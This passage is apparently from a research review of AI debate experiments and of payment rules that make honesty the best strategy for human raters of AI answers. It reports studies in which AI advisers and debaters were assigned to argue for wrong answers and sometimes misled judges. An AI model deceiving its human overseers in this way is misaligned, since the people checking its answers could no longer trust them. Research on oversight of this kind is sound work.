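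The score also rewarded judges for predicting which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Debaters who had read the story rated about 10% of these answers as completely arguable and another 3% as wrong or probably wrong. A judge who suspects such a problem scores better by guessing what the author had in mind than by reporting what the story supports.

Michael and colleagues then looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts and found that many had more than one. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round. Better incentives might reduce both mistakes. The penalty for continuing probably encouraged judges to stop early, because a judge who was 80% sure would gain from another round only if they expected to end up at least about 82% sure. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the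 honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and paying the judge differently wouldn't have helped.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories but replaced the human debaters with language models. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds and at most 900 words. People were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

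The researchers recruited 30 judges through an annotation platform and kept 21 after a test. To avoid using the answer key to select judges, they kept those who agreed with other judges and explained their answers well. A judge who knew this and wanted to stay had the same incentive as a rater paid a bonus for agreement. The paper's main text doesn't describe the judges' pay. Judges stated their confidence in each answer, from 5% to 95%. These numbers were informative, because dropping answers below 75% kept about two thirds of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

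### Judges who already have an opinion

Hardly any of the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment leaned towards an answer before the debate began. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead tested judges who already held views on the topic, using 121 factual claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each judge called a claim true or false, went through three rounds with one or two AI advisers, and then answered again.

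Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of their debates and 22.9% of their consultancies. The two groups of judges weren't quite comparable. The researchers picked all 51 debate judges from the earlier consultancy sessions for their thoughtful engagement and well-expressed reasoning. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been more careful, though both groups started from about the same accuracy.

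Participants earned about $16 an hour for the screening survey, and Rahman and colleagues mention no bonus for accuracy in the later sessions. People may care about more than money on a subject like this. A sceptic who privately finds the evidence for a vaccine persuasive might still answer "false" out of loyalty to a side, and would lose no money by doing so on flat pay. We can't tell from the experiment how many of the people who kept a wrong answer believed it.

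Judges also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers treated these ratings as probabilities and calculated Brier scores, the average squared error. The scores were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. Under the quadratic payment rule with a $1 maximum, the judges would have earned about 77 cents per debate and 67 cents per consultancy, compared with 75 cents for always answering 50%. Paying for accuracy would therefore have given the consultancy judges a good reason to report less confidence. Some of the error may come from the scale itself, because some judges reported less than 40% confidence in an answer they had just chosen from two, so they probably didn't mean the number as a probability.

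*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and most recent of these experiments. It analysed the answers of 507 people from Prolific to questions on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets, on which most people have weak opinions. Each person saw only one session. In the basic debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, and judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

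The gain from debate may look larger than it is, because that group happened to start well below 50%. Human judges in all conditions averaged 48.5% beforehand, and the gain from that baseline is nine points. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across conditions. Some participants received bonuses, but Carro and colleagues don't say that any depended on accuracy. The researchers did, however, use answers only from participants who passed an attention check and didn't finish suspiciously fast. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507.

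The researchers also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the experiment, they sorted judges who had seen the same debate into groups of three and counted votes. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups, and in 65.3% when each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence. Discussion didn't help. Among people who talked for three to ten minutes after the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

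The small benefit from weighting came from judges who had nothing to gain by sounding confident, because the researchers formed the groups only after the judging. The benefit may not carry over to raters who know that sounding confident gives them more influence.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Accuracy before or without help | After a single adviser | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
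| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Close to guessing | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | Close to guessing | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat a single adviser by nine or ten points, except in the debates with GPT-4. Part of that advantage comes from how the comparison was set up, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time and a real assistant would usually be right more often.

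Overall accuracy varied much more, and the hidden text probably explains most of that. A genuine quotation can settle a question about a story, and the software told judges which quotations were genuine. The COVID-19 debaters also cited sources, but the researchers supplied misinformation for the side defending the false version to cite. In the experiment on scientific subjects, judges had no verified evidence and had agreed not to look anything up. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to need verifiable evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct.

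Debater skill explains the one row where debate didn't help. In 2023, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted was repetition. As a dishonest adviser, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest humans. A more skilful adviser therefore makes consultancy more dangerous, but in debate the opponent can use the same skill to expose the lie.

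Debate length may help explain the failures in 2022. In a one-turn debate, neither side can reply to the other, and some of Michael and colleagues' judges made mistakes because they stopped after one turn. But the later experiments also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established. Letting judges ask questions seems to matter least. Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from the judge, and accuracy was identical.

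None of these experiments tested prover-estimator debate, and Carro and colleagues, writing in October 2026, mention it only as theoretical work.

### Judges who rely on an AI adviser

A rater is more likely to have one AI assistant than two debaters, and the consultancies give some idea of how much people would rely on it. From Rahman and colleagues' figures, we can work out how often judges ended up on the adviser's side:

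| | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser agreed with the judge's first answer | 90% | 81% |
| Adviser disagreed with the judge's first answer | 75% | 51% |

About half the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when an adviser argued for a wrong one. Overall, judges sided with the adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but not well enough to benefit from the advice.

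Raters over-rely on an assistant when they follow it more than its accuracy justifies, and a bonus for accuracy can encourage this. Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time alone and the assistant is right 80% of the time. A rater who can't tell when the assistant is wrong earns the most by copying it every time. The developer is then paying for ratings that add no information to the assistant's answers.

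A rater's independent opinion is useful even if the rater is no more accurate than the model. Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates. It was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the human judges, and agreed with them on 67.9% of claims. If those accuracy figures hold for the claims that both judged, both were right on about 54% and both wrong on 14%, so when they agreed, they were right 79% of the time. The developer could send the other third of the claims, where they disagreed, to an expert. If the human judges had copied GPT-4o, there would have been no disagreements to show which claims needed checking.

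This is a simple form of hybridisation, which combines separate judgements from people and AI systems. In rater assistance, the AI system helps the person reach a judgement. AISI cites Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind on both methods, and lists as an open question whether people tend to ignore such help or follow it uncritically. The two methods partly conflict, because a rater who has seen the AI's judgement no longer gives an independent one.

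*FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. The experiment used "sandwiching", which means choosing tasks where the model beats unaided people but not experts, so that the experts can supply the right answers. Carro and colleagues had less success with a chat between one person and two AI systems that argued for opposite answers. The person had already read a debate, and accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1% after the chat, which could easily be chance.

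Amplification raises a different problem for pay. The research organisation Ought studied the idea behind it, known as factored cognition, by having people work on parts of a problem without seeing the whole. This makes it harder to steer the result, because a person with one small piece may not know which final answer it supports. But if everyone's bonus depends on the final answer, each person's pay depends mostly on other people's work. Suppose ten people each answer one question, each is right 95% of the time when careful, and the final answer is right only if all ten are. A careful person earns the bonus 60% of the time, while someone who flips a coin still earns it 32% of the time if the others are careful. Carelessness lowers this person's chance of a bonus by 28 percentage points, compared with 45 if the bonus depended on their own answer.

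### What the judges stood to gain

| Experiment | Money | Other incentives | Did honesty pay best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hourly wage, whatever the score | Leaderboard based on a proper scoring rule | No difference in money; best for the average score |
| Khan and colleagues | Main text doesn't say | Selection for agreement and good explanations | For selection, only if others seemed likely to agree |
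| Rahman and colleagues | About $16 an hour for screening; no accuracy bonus mentioned | Selection for thoughtful engagement and reasoning | No known difference in money |
| Carro and colleagues | Hourly pay; some bonuses, with no stated link to accuracy | Attention check and review of submissions | No known difference in money |

None of these experiments gave two groups of judges the same debates under different pay rules. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate judges earned 47% more per hour than consultancy judges, but the two groups also used different protocols, and hourly earnings depend partly on how fast people work. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues let judges earn a bonus for the right verdict. They measured the effect of manipulative rhetoric but did not measure the effect of the bonus.

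The results therefore measure how accurate the judges were, but not whether they saw honesty as their best strategy. Many judges evidently tried to get the answer right even on an hourly wage. But some were selected for their care, and six of Michael and colleagues' participants were also running the study, so ordinary raters may not try as hard for the same wage.

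## How can one test whether honesty is the obviously best strategy in a protocol?

One can do part of the test without participants, by working out from the protocol's rules which results a rater might get from honesty and from each alternative, then comparing them using Li's definition. It is harder to test whether raters recognize that honesty is their best strategy, because a rater who gives a false report may be mistaken rather than dishonest.

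### Giving raters a belief

Experimenters can give participants a belief, so that the experimenters know what an honest report would be. Danz and colleagues did this with urns, and a similar method works with AI answers. The experimenter takes ten answers that pharmacists have checked, truthfully tells the rater that eight are correct, and draws one at random without showing its text. An honest rater would then report an 80% chance that the drawn answer is correct.

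The experimenter can also give the rater a private signal of known reliability. Suppose half the answers in a large stack are correct, and a checking program that is right 80% of the time labels the drawn answer correct. The rater should again be 80% sure that the answer is correct. Signals take longer to explain, but they can give two raters different beliefs about the same answer, which is necessary for testing peer prediction or voting.

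Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, point out a problem with tests that give participants their beliefs. If the question is very easy, participants may suspect a trick, and if it takes some calculation, a false report may just be a mistake. So they had pairs of students discuss each question in a chat window before entering a joint answer. The transcripts often showed what the pair believed and the reasons for their answer.

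Under the binarized scoring rule, every pair correctly reported odds of 12 in 20. When pairs had to work out the odds from two signals, 95% got them wrong. But in the transcripts, pairs departed from their stated beliefs on only 8 of about 670 questions, so almost all the false reports seem to have been mistakes. The method could miss some lies, though, because a student who wants to lie has to suggest it to a partner, and pairs usually misreported less than individuals on the easy questions.

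These results also cast some doubt on whether Danz and colleagues' finding generalizes. Healy and Kagel's students saw the numbers too, but only 15% of individuals misreported a 50% chance and 3% a 60% chance. In Pittsburgh, the rates were 25% at 50:50 and 53% at uneven odds. Healy and Kagel suspect the screen design, since the Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider and their own students typed a number. The odds may also matter. Someone who is 60% sure is already close to 50% and has little reason to move towards it, while the uneven odds in Pittsburgh were all 20 or 30 points away.

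### Indirect and direct tests

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, divide existing tests into two kinds. An indirect test looks at behaviour within the mechanism. For example, the experimenter explains the incentives in detail to only some participants. If the incentives work, those participants should report honestly more often than the others.

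A direct test removes the question about beliefs and offers participants only the incentives, as when the Pittsburgh students picked a pair of winning chances from a list. Most participants should choose the option the designer expects. The binarized rule failed both tests.

A protocol needs to pass both tests, because people can be honest for reasons unrelated to the incentives. Healy and Kagel also gave 60 students a rule that pays in proportion to stated confidence. A student who was 60% sure could raise their chance of the prize from 52% to 60% by claiming certainty, but 90% of individuals still reported 60%. A one-day trial could therefore mislead a platform into thinking this rule works well.

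With the two tickets, the direct test is to ask people whether they would rather have an 80% chance of a dollar or a 20% chance. The answer is so obvious that the question is almost silly, which is a good sign for the protocol.

### Changing one feature at a time

Li compared pairs of mechanisms that give honest participants the same result. Karni's procedure provides a similar pair for raters, who either state a number before the computer draws the lottery (the direct version) or see the lottery before they choose (the single choice). An honest rater gets the same result in both, but honesty is obviously dominant only in the single choice, provided we count the ticket as an outcome.

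If the single choice does better, it may be because the rater picks an option instead of stating a number, or because the rater knows which lottery counts. A price list can separate these explanations. It shows the ticket next to lotteries of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and the rater picks one of the two in every row. In one version, the computer draws the row that counts after the rater has chosen. In the other, it marks that row in advance.

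| Format | How the rater answers | When they learn which lottery counts | Is honesty obviously dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | States a number | Afterwards | No |
| Price list | Picks in every row | Afterwards | No |
| Price list with a marked row | Picks in every row | Beforehand | Yes |
| Single choice | Picks once | Beforehand | Yes |

Marking the row changes nothing else on the screen, so it isolates the effect of obviousness, as live bidding did in Berlin. Healy warns in *ExpEcon Methods* that if people choose differently when they see one decision than when they see several, the cause may be the payment rule, or the extra options may have changed what they want. The marked list is the "framed control" he recommends for this problem, because it shows all the decisions but pays for only one, which participants know in advance.

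### An experiment on rating AI answers

The following experiment, which nobody appears to have run, combines these tests. A reduced version could serve as one of the small trial experiments that AISI asks for to improve later studies of oversight protocols. The participants would be people who rate AI outputs for a living.

1. Each participant rates 20 AI answers about medicines, all of which pharmacists have already checked. For ten of them, the text stays covered, and the participant learns only how many of the ten answers in the stack are correct: two, three, five, seven or eight. The participant reads and judges the other ten.
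2. Half the participants state a number, as in Karni's direct version. The other half make a single choice between the ticket and a lottery.
3. Half of each group see what every possible response would earn them. The rest learn only that honesty gives them the best chance of the prize. In the single-choice version, these participants see a plain question, such as "Is there more than a 70% chance that this answer is correct?", and their yes or no has the same consequences as picking the ticket or the lottery.
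4. Half of each resulting group also read a short debate before responding. When the text is visible, two AI systems argue about that answer. When it is covered, they argue about whether the model is reliable on medicines, using the same two speeches for every answer in the stack. Participants know this, so the speeches give them no reason to change their belief.
5. At the end, the computer draws one item for each participant and pays $10 if their ticket or lottery wins.

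Paying for one random item stops people from hedging across items, but it works only if they treat each item as if it were the only one. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, propose a way to test whether they do, using the same participants and without changing the experiment's core design.

The main measure is the share of misreports on the covered answers. To compare numbers with choices fairly, the experimenter always sets the lottery 10 points above or below the given belief and counts any response that gets the participant the worse option as a misreport. If the belief is 80% and the lottery is 70%, choosing the lottery and stating a number below 70 are both misreports. Someone responding at random would misreport on half the choices but only 40% of the numbers, so this measure slightly favours the numbers. The experimenter should also record false numbers that still get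 the participant the better option, but these have no equivalent in a single choice.

The experimenter would also measure accuracy on the visible answers, time and comprehension. To compare accuracy across formats, all participants would mark each visible answer as correct or incorrect before responding. Extra time on a covered answer suggests confusion, because there is nothing to read, but extra time on a visible answer may mean careful reading. To test comprehension, the experimenter could ask participants what a person who is 80% sure should report, and pay a small bonus for good advice. Comprehension seems worth checking because participants in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) found a close relative of Karni's direct version the hardest method to understand. In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and De Haan (2022) also asked participants how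 frustrating they found each screen, and frustration matters for people who will use a screen all day.

A smaller ninth group would use a rule that rewards false reports, as Healy and Kagel's did. The experimenter should publish the plan in advance, including which results would count against the single choice:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| When participants see the payoffs, the single choice doesn't reduce misreports | Making honesty obvious doesn't help these raters |
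| Single-choice misreports increase when participants see the payoffs | The protocol fails the indirect test |
| The uninformative speeches increase misreports | Debate sways reports even when raters know the odds |
| Misreports fall, but so does accuracy on visible answers | The protocol gets honest reports at the expense of careful reading |
| Participants are just as honest when the rule rewards lying | Something other than the payment rule keeps them honest |

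### How many people would it take?

Suppose 30% of participants misreport when they state a number, and the single choice reduces this to 20%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each person gives one report, the number needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8\,]}{(0.3-0.2)^2} \approx 290.$$

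The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a smaller fall, from 30% to 25%, would take about 1,250 people per group.

To compare numbers with choices among participants who see the payoffs, the experimenter can combine those who read a debate with those who didn't. Having 145 people in each of the experiment's eight main groups, or 1,160 altogether, is then enough to put 290 on each side of this comparison.

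Other questions need more people. Suppose that showing the payoffs raises misreports from 20% to 30% when raters report numbers, but leaves them at 20% when raters make a single choice. Detecting that difference takes about 540 people for each combination of format and information, or 2,160 in total. To rule out that showing the payoffs raises misreports by more than 5 points, when the true rate is 20% with or without them, the experimenter needs about 790 people in each group.

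Asking each person for more reports reduces the number of people needed only up to a point, because some people misreport repeatedly and others never do. The margins of error in Danz and colleagues' data imply a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 between two reports by the same student. At a correlation of 0.45, a test that needs 290 people with one report each would need about 146 with ten reports each and 132 with a hundred. The Pittsburgh groups were too small to detect modest effects reliably. For instance, the overall fall in false reports among students with the calculator wasn't statistically significant.

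If participants interact, their reports become correlated. For groups of $m$ people whose reports have a correlation of $\rho$, the experimenter has to multiply the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.2, a sample of 290 people has to increase to 464. Judges who never meet but read the same debate may also make the same mistakes, so the experiment should use many debates.

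### Would the results hold for working raters?

Much of the evidence on these mechanisms comes from students, and the best protocol may depend on who uses it. Hao and Houser found that the clock version of Karni's mechanism works better than the direct version only if enough participants are naive. A format that helps beginners could make little difference to experienced raters. This is a good reason to recruit working raters from the start, even though they cost more and are harder to find.

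The stakes are also lower in the laboratory, where a participant might lose a $10 prize, than on a platform, where a rater whose account is closed may lose their income. *Bringing it all back home* (Janas, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) examines how payment affects what researchers conclude about truth-telling in samples of the general population, where unpaid measures are becoming more common. But no laboratory prize can reproduce a rater's worry about the next contract. A platform could come closer by randomly assigning pay rules to raters who agree to take part, guaranteeing that nobody earns less than before, and mixing a few covered answers into their normal work.

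Such a trial could last a month, long enough for raters to see what different answers earn and discuss it with each other. If misreports are rare in the first week but common by the fourth, a one-hour laboratory test would have been misleading. Misreports could also start out common and become rare, much as the Berlin bidders caught up after a few auctions.

Participants may also try to give researchers the results they seem to want (experimenter demand). Telling participants that honesty is their best strategy strongly hints that the researchers want honesty. If every group receives this hint, it can't easily explain a difference between groups, but it may make all of them more honest than raters would normally be. The group whose rule rewards lying gives some idea of how large this effect is. Its instructions would have to omit the hint, which would be false there, so the experimenter would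 need to compare it with a group whose rule rewards honesty but whose instructions also omit the hint.

Covered answers are the most artificial part of the experiment, because a rater who is told "eight out of ten" hasn't spent five minutes reaching that number and has no pride invested in it. The economist Uri Gneezy argues that his field has become too attached to its standard methods, including given values and abstract instructions, and recommends adapting them to the context. One adaptation for raters could be to add Healy and Kagel's chats to some of the visible answers. Researchers could then see from the transcript whether two raters agreed that an answer was wrong but reported it as correct because reviewers like its style.

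### Can AI models stand in for the participants?

Testing people is slow and expensive, so a developer may be tempted to test protocols on language models instead. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined this approach for auctions in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. They had five models bid in seven settings and compared the models' errors with human results reconstructed from published experiments. Running more than 1,000 auctions with over 5,000 simulated GPT-4o bidders cost less than $400.

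The models were poor substitutes for people in most respects. Human bidders usually bid too much in second-price auctions, but three of the five models mostly bid too little. Each model's errors were about the same size as people's in at most two of the five settings where each bidder has a private value for the item.

The three large models that didn't reason at length before answering (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reproduced some of the differences between formats. Like people, they made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, and smaller ones with an ascending clock wherever there was enough data. Across five formats, the rank correlation between people's errors and GPT-4o's was 0.60, which means that the two rankings put eight of the ten pairs of formats in the same order.

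Better strategic reasoning didn't make a model a better substitute for people. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length, bid almost perfectly, so its errors didn't show which formats people find hard. The small Llama-3-8B made large errors, but they ranked the formats in nearly the opposite order to people's errors. The most capable models of 2026 may therefore be among the least useful for this purpose.

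Shah and colleagues recommend using several models to screen designs, but not to predict the size or direction of human errors. For example, a developer could use them to drop the most confusing of a dozen payment screens before recruiting anyone. Even this use goes beyond the evidence, which comes from auctions rather than rating. A simulated rater also doesn't need the money and has no account to lose, so it can't show how a worried person would respond to the rules.

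### Do more honest reports make a better reward model?

A developer wants honest reports mainly because they should lead to a better model, and should test separately whether they do. Raters using each format could judge the same few thousand answers, and the developer could train a separate reward model on each set of judgements. Pharmacists would then check new answers to make pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the developer would measure how often each reward model scores the correct one higher. If two reward models disagree on 10% of the pairs and one is 2 percentage points more accurate, detecting the difference takes about 2,000 pairs. The developer should also repeat the training with different samples of raters, because one reward model may do better by luck.

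The comparison should hold total cost constant, not the number of judgements. Raters may be more honest when making a single choice, but a choice gives the developer less information than a probability. Asking for probabilities could therefore produce the better reward model even with more misreports.

The benefit of honesty also depends on the kind of misreport it replaces. If the false reports are coin flips, reducing them from 30% to 20% of all judgements helps about as much as collecting 31% more judgements, at least for pairs on which opinion is nearly even. The developer could buy the extra judgements instead if they cost less than the new protocol. But extra judgements can't correct false reports that all favour confident prose.

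The last step is to use each reward model to pick the highest-scoring of, say, 16 answers to each new question, and have pharmacists check the picks without knowing which reward model was used. This selection tends to expose a reward model's mistakes, because an answer it overrates is more likely to be picked. If the reward model trained on more honest reports does no better, its raters may have been honest about answers they couldn't judge. The developer would then gain more from hiring pharmacists or giving raters more time than from improving the payment rule.
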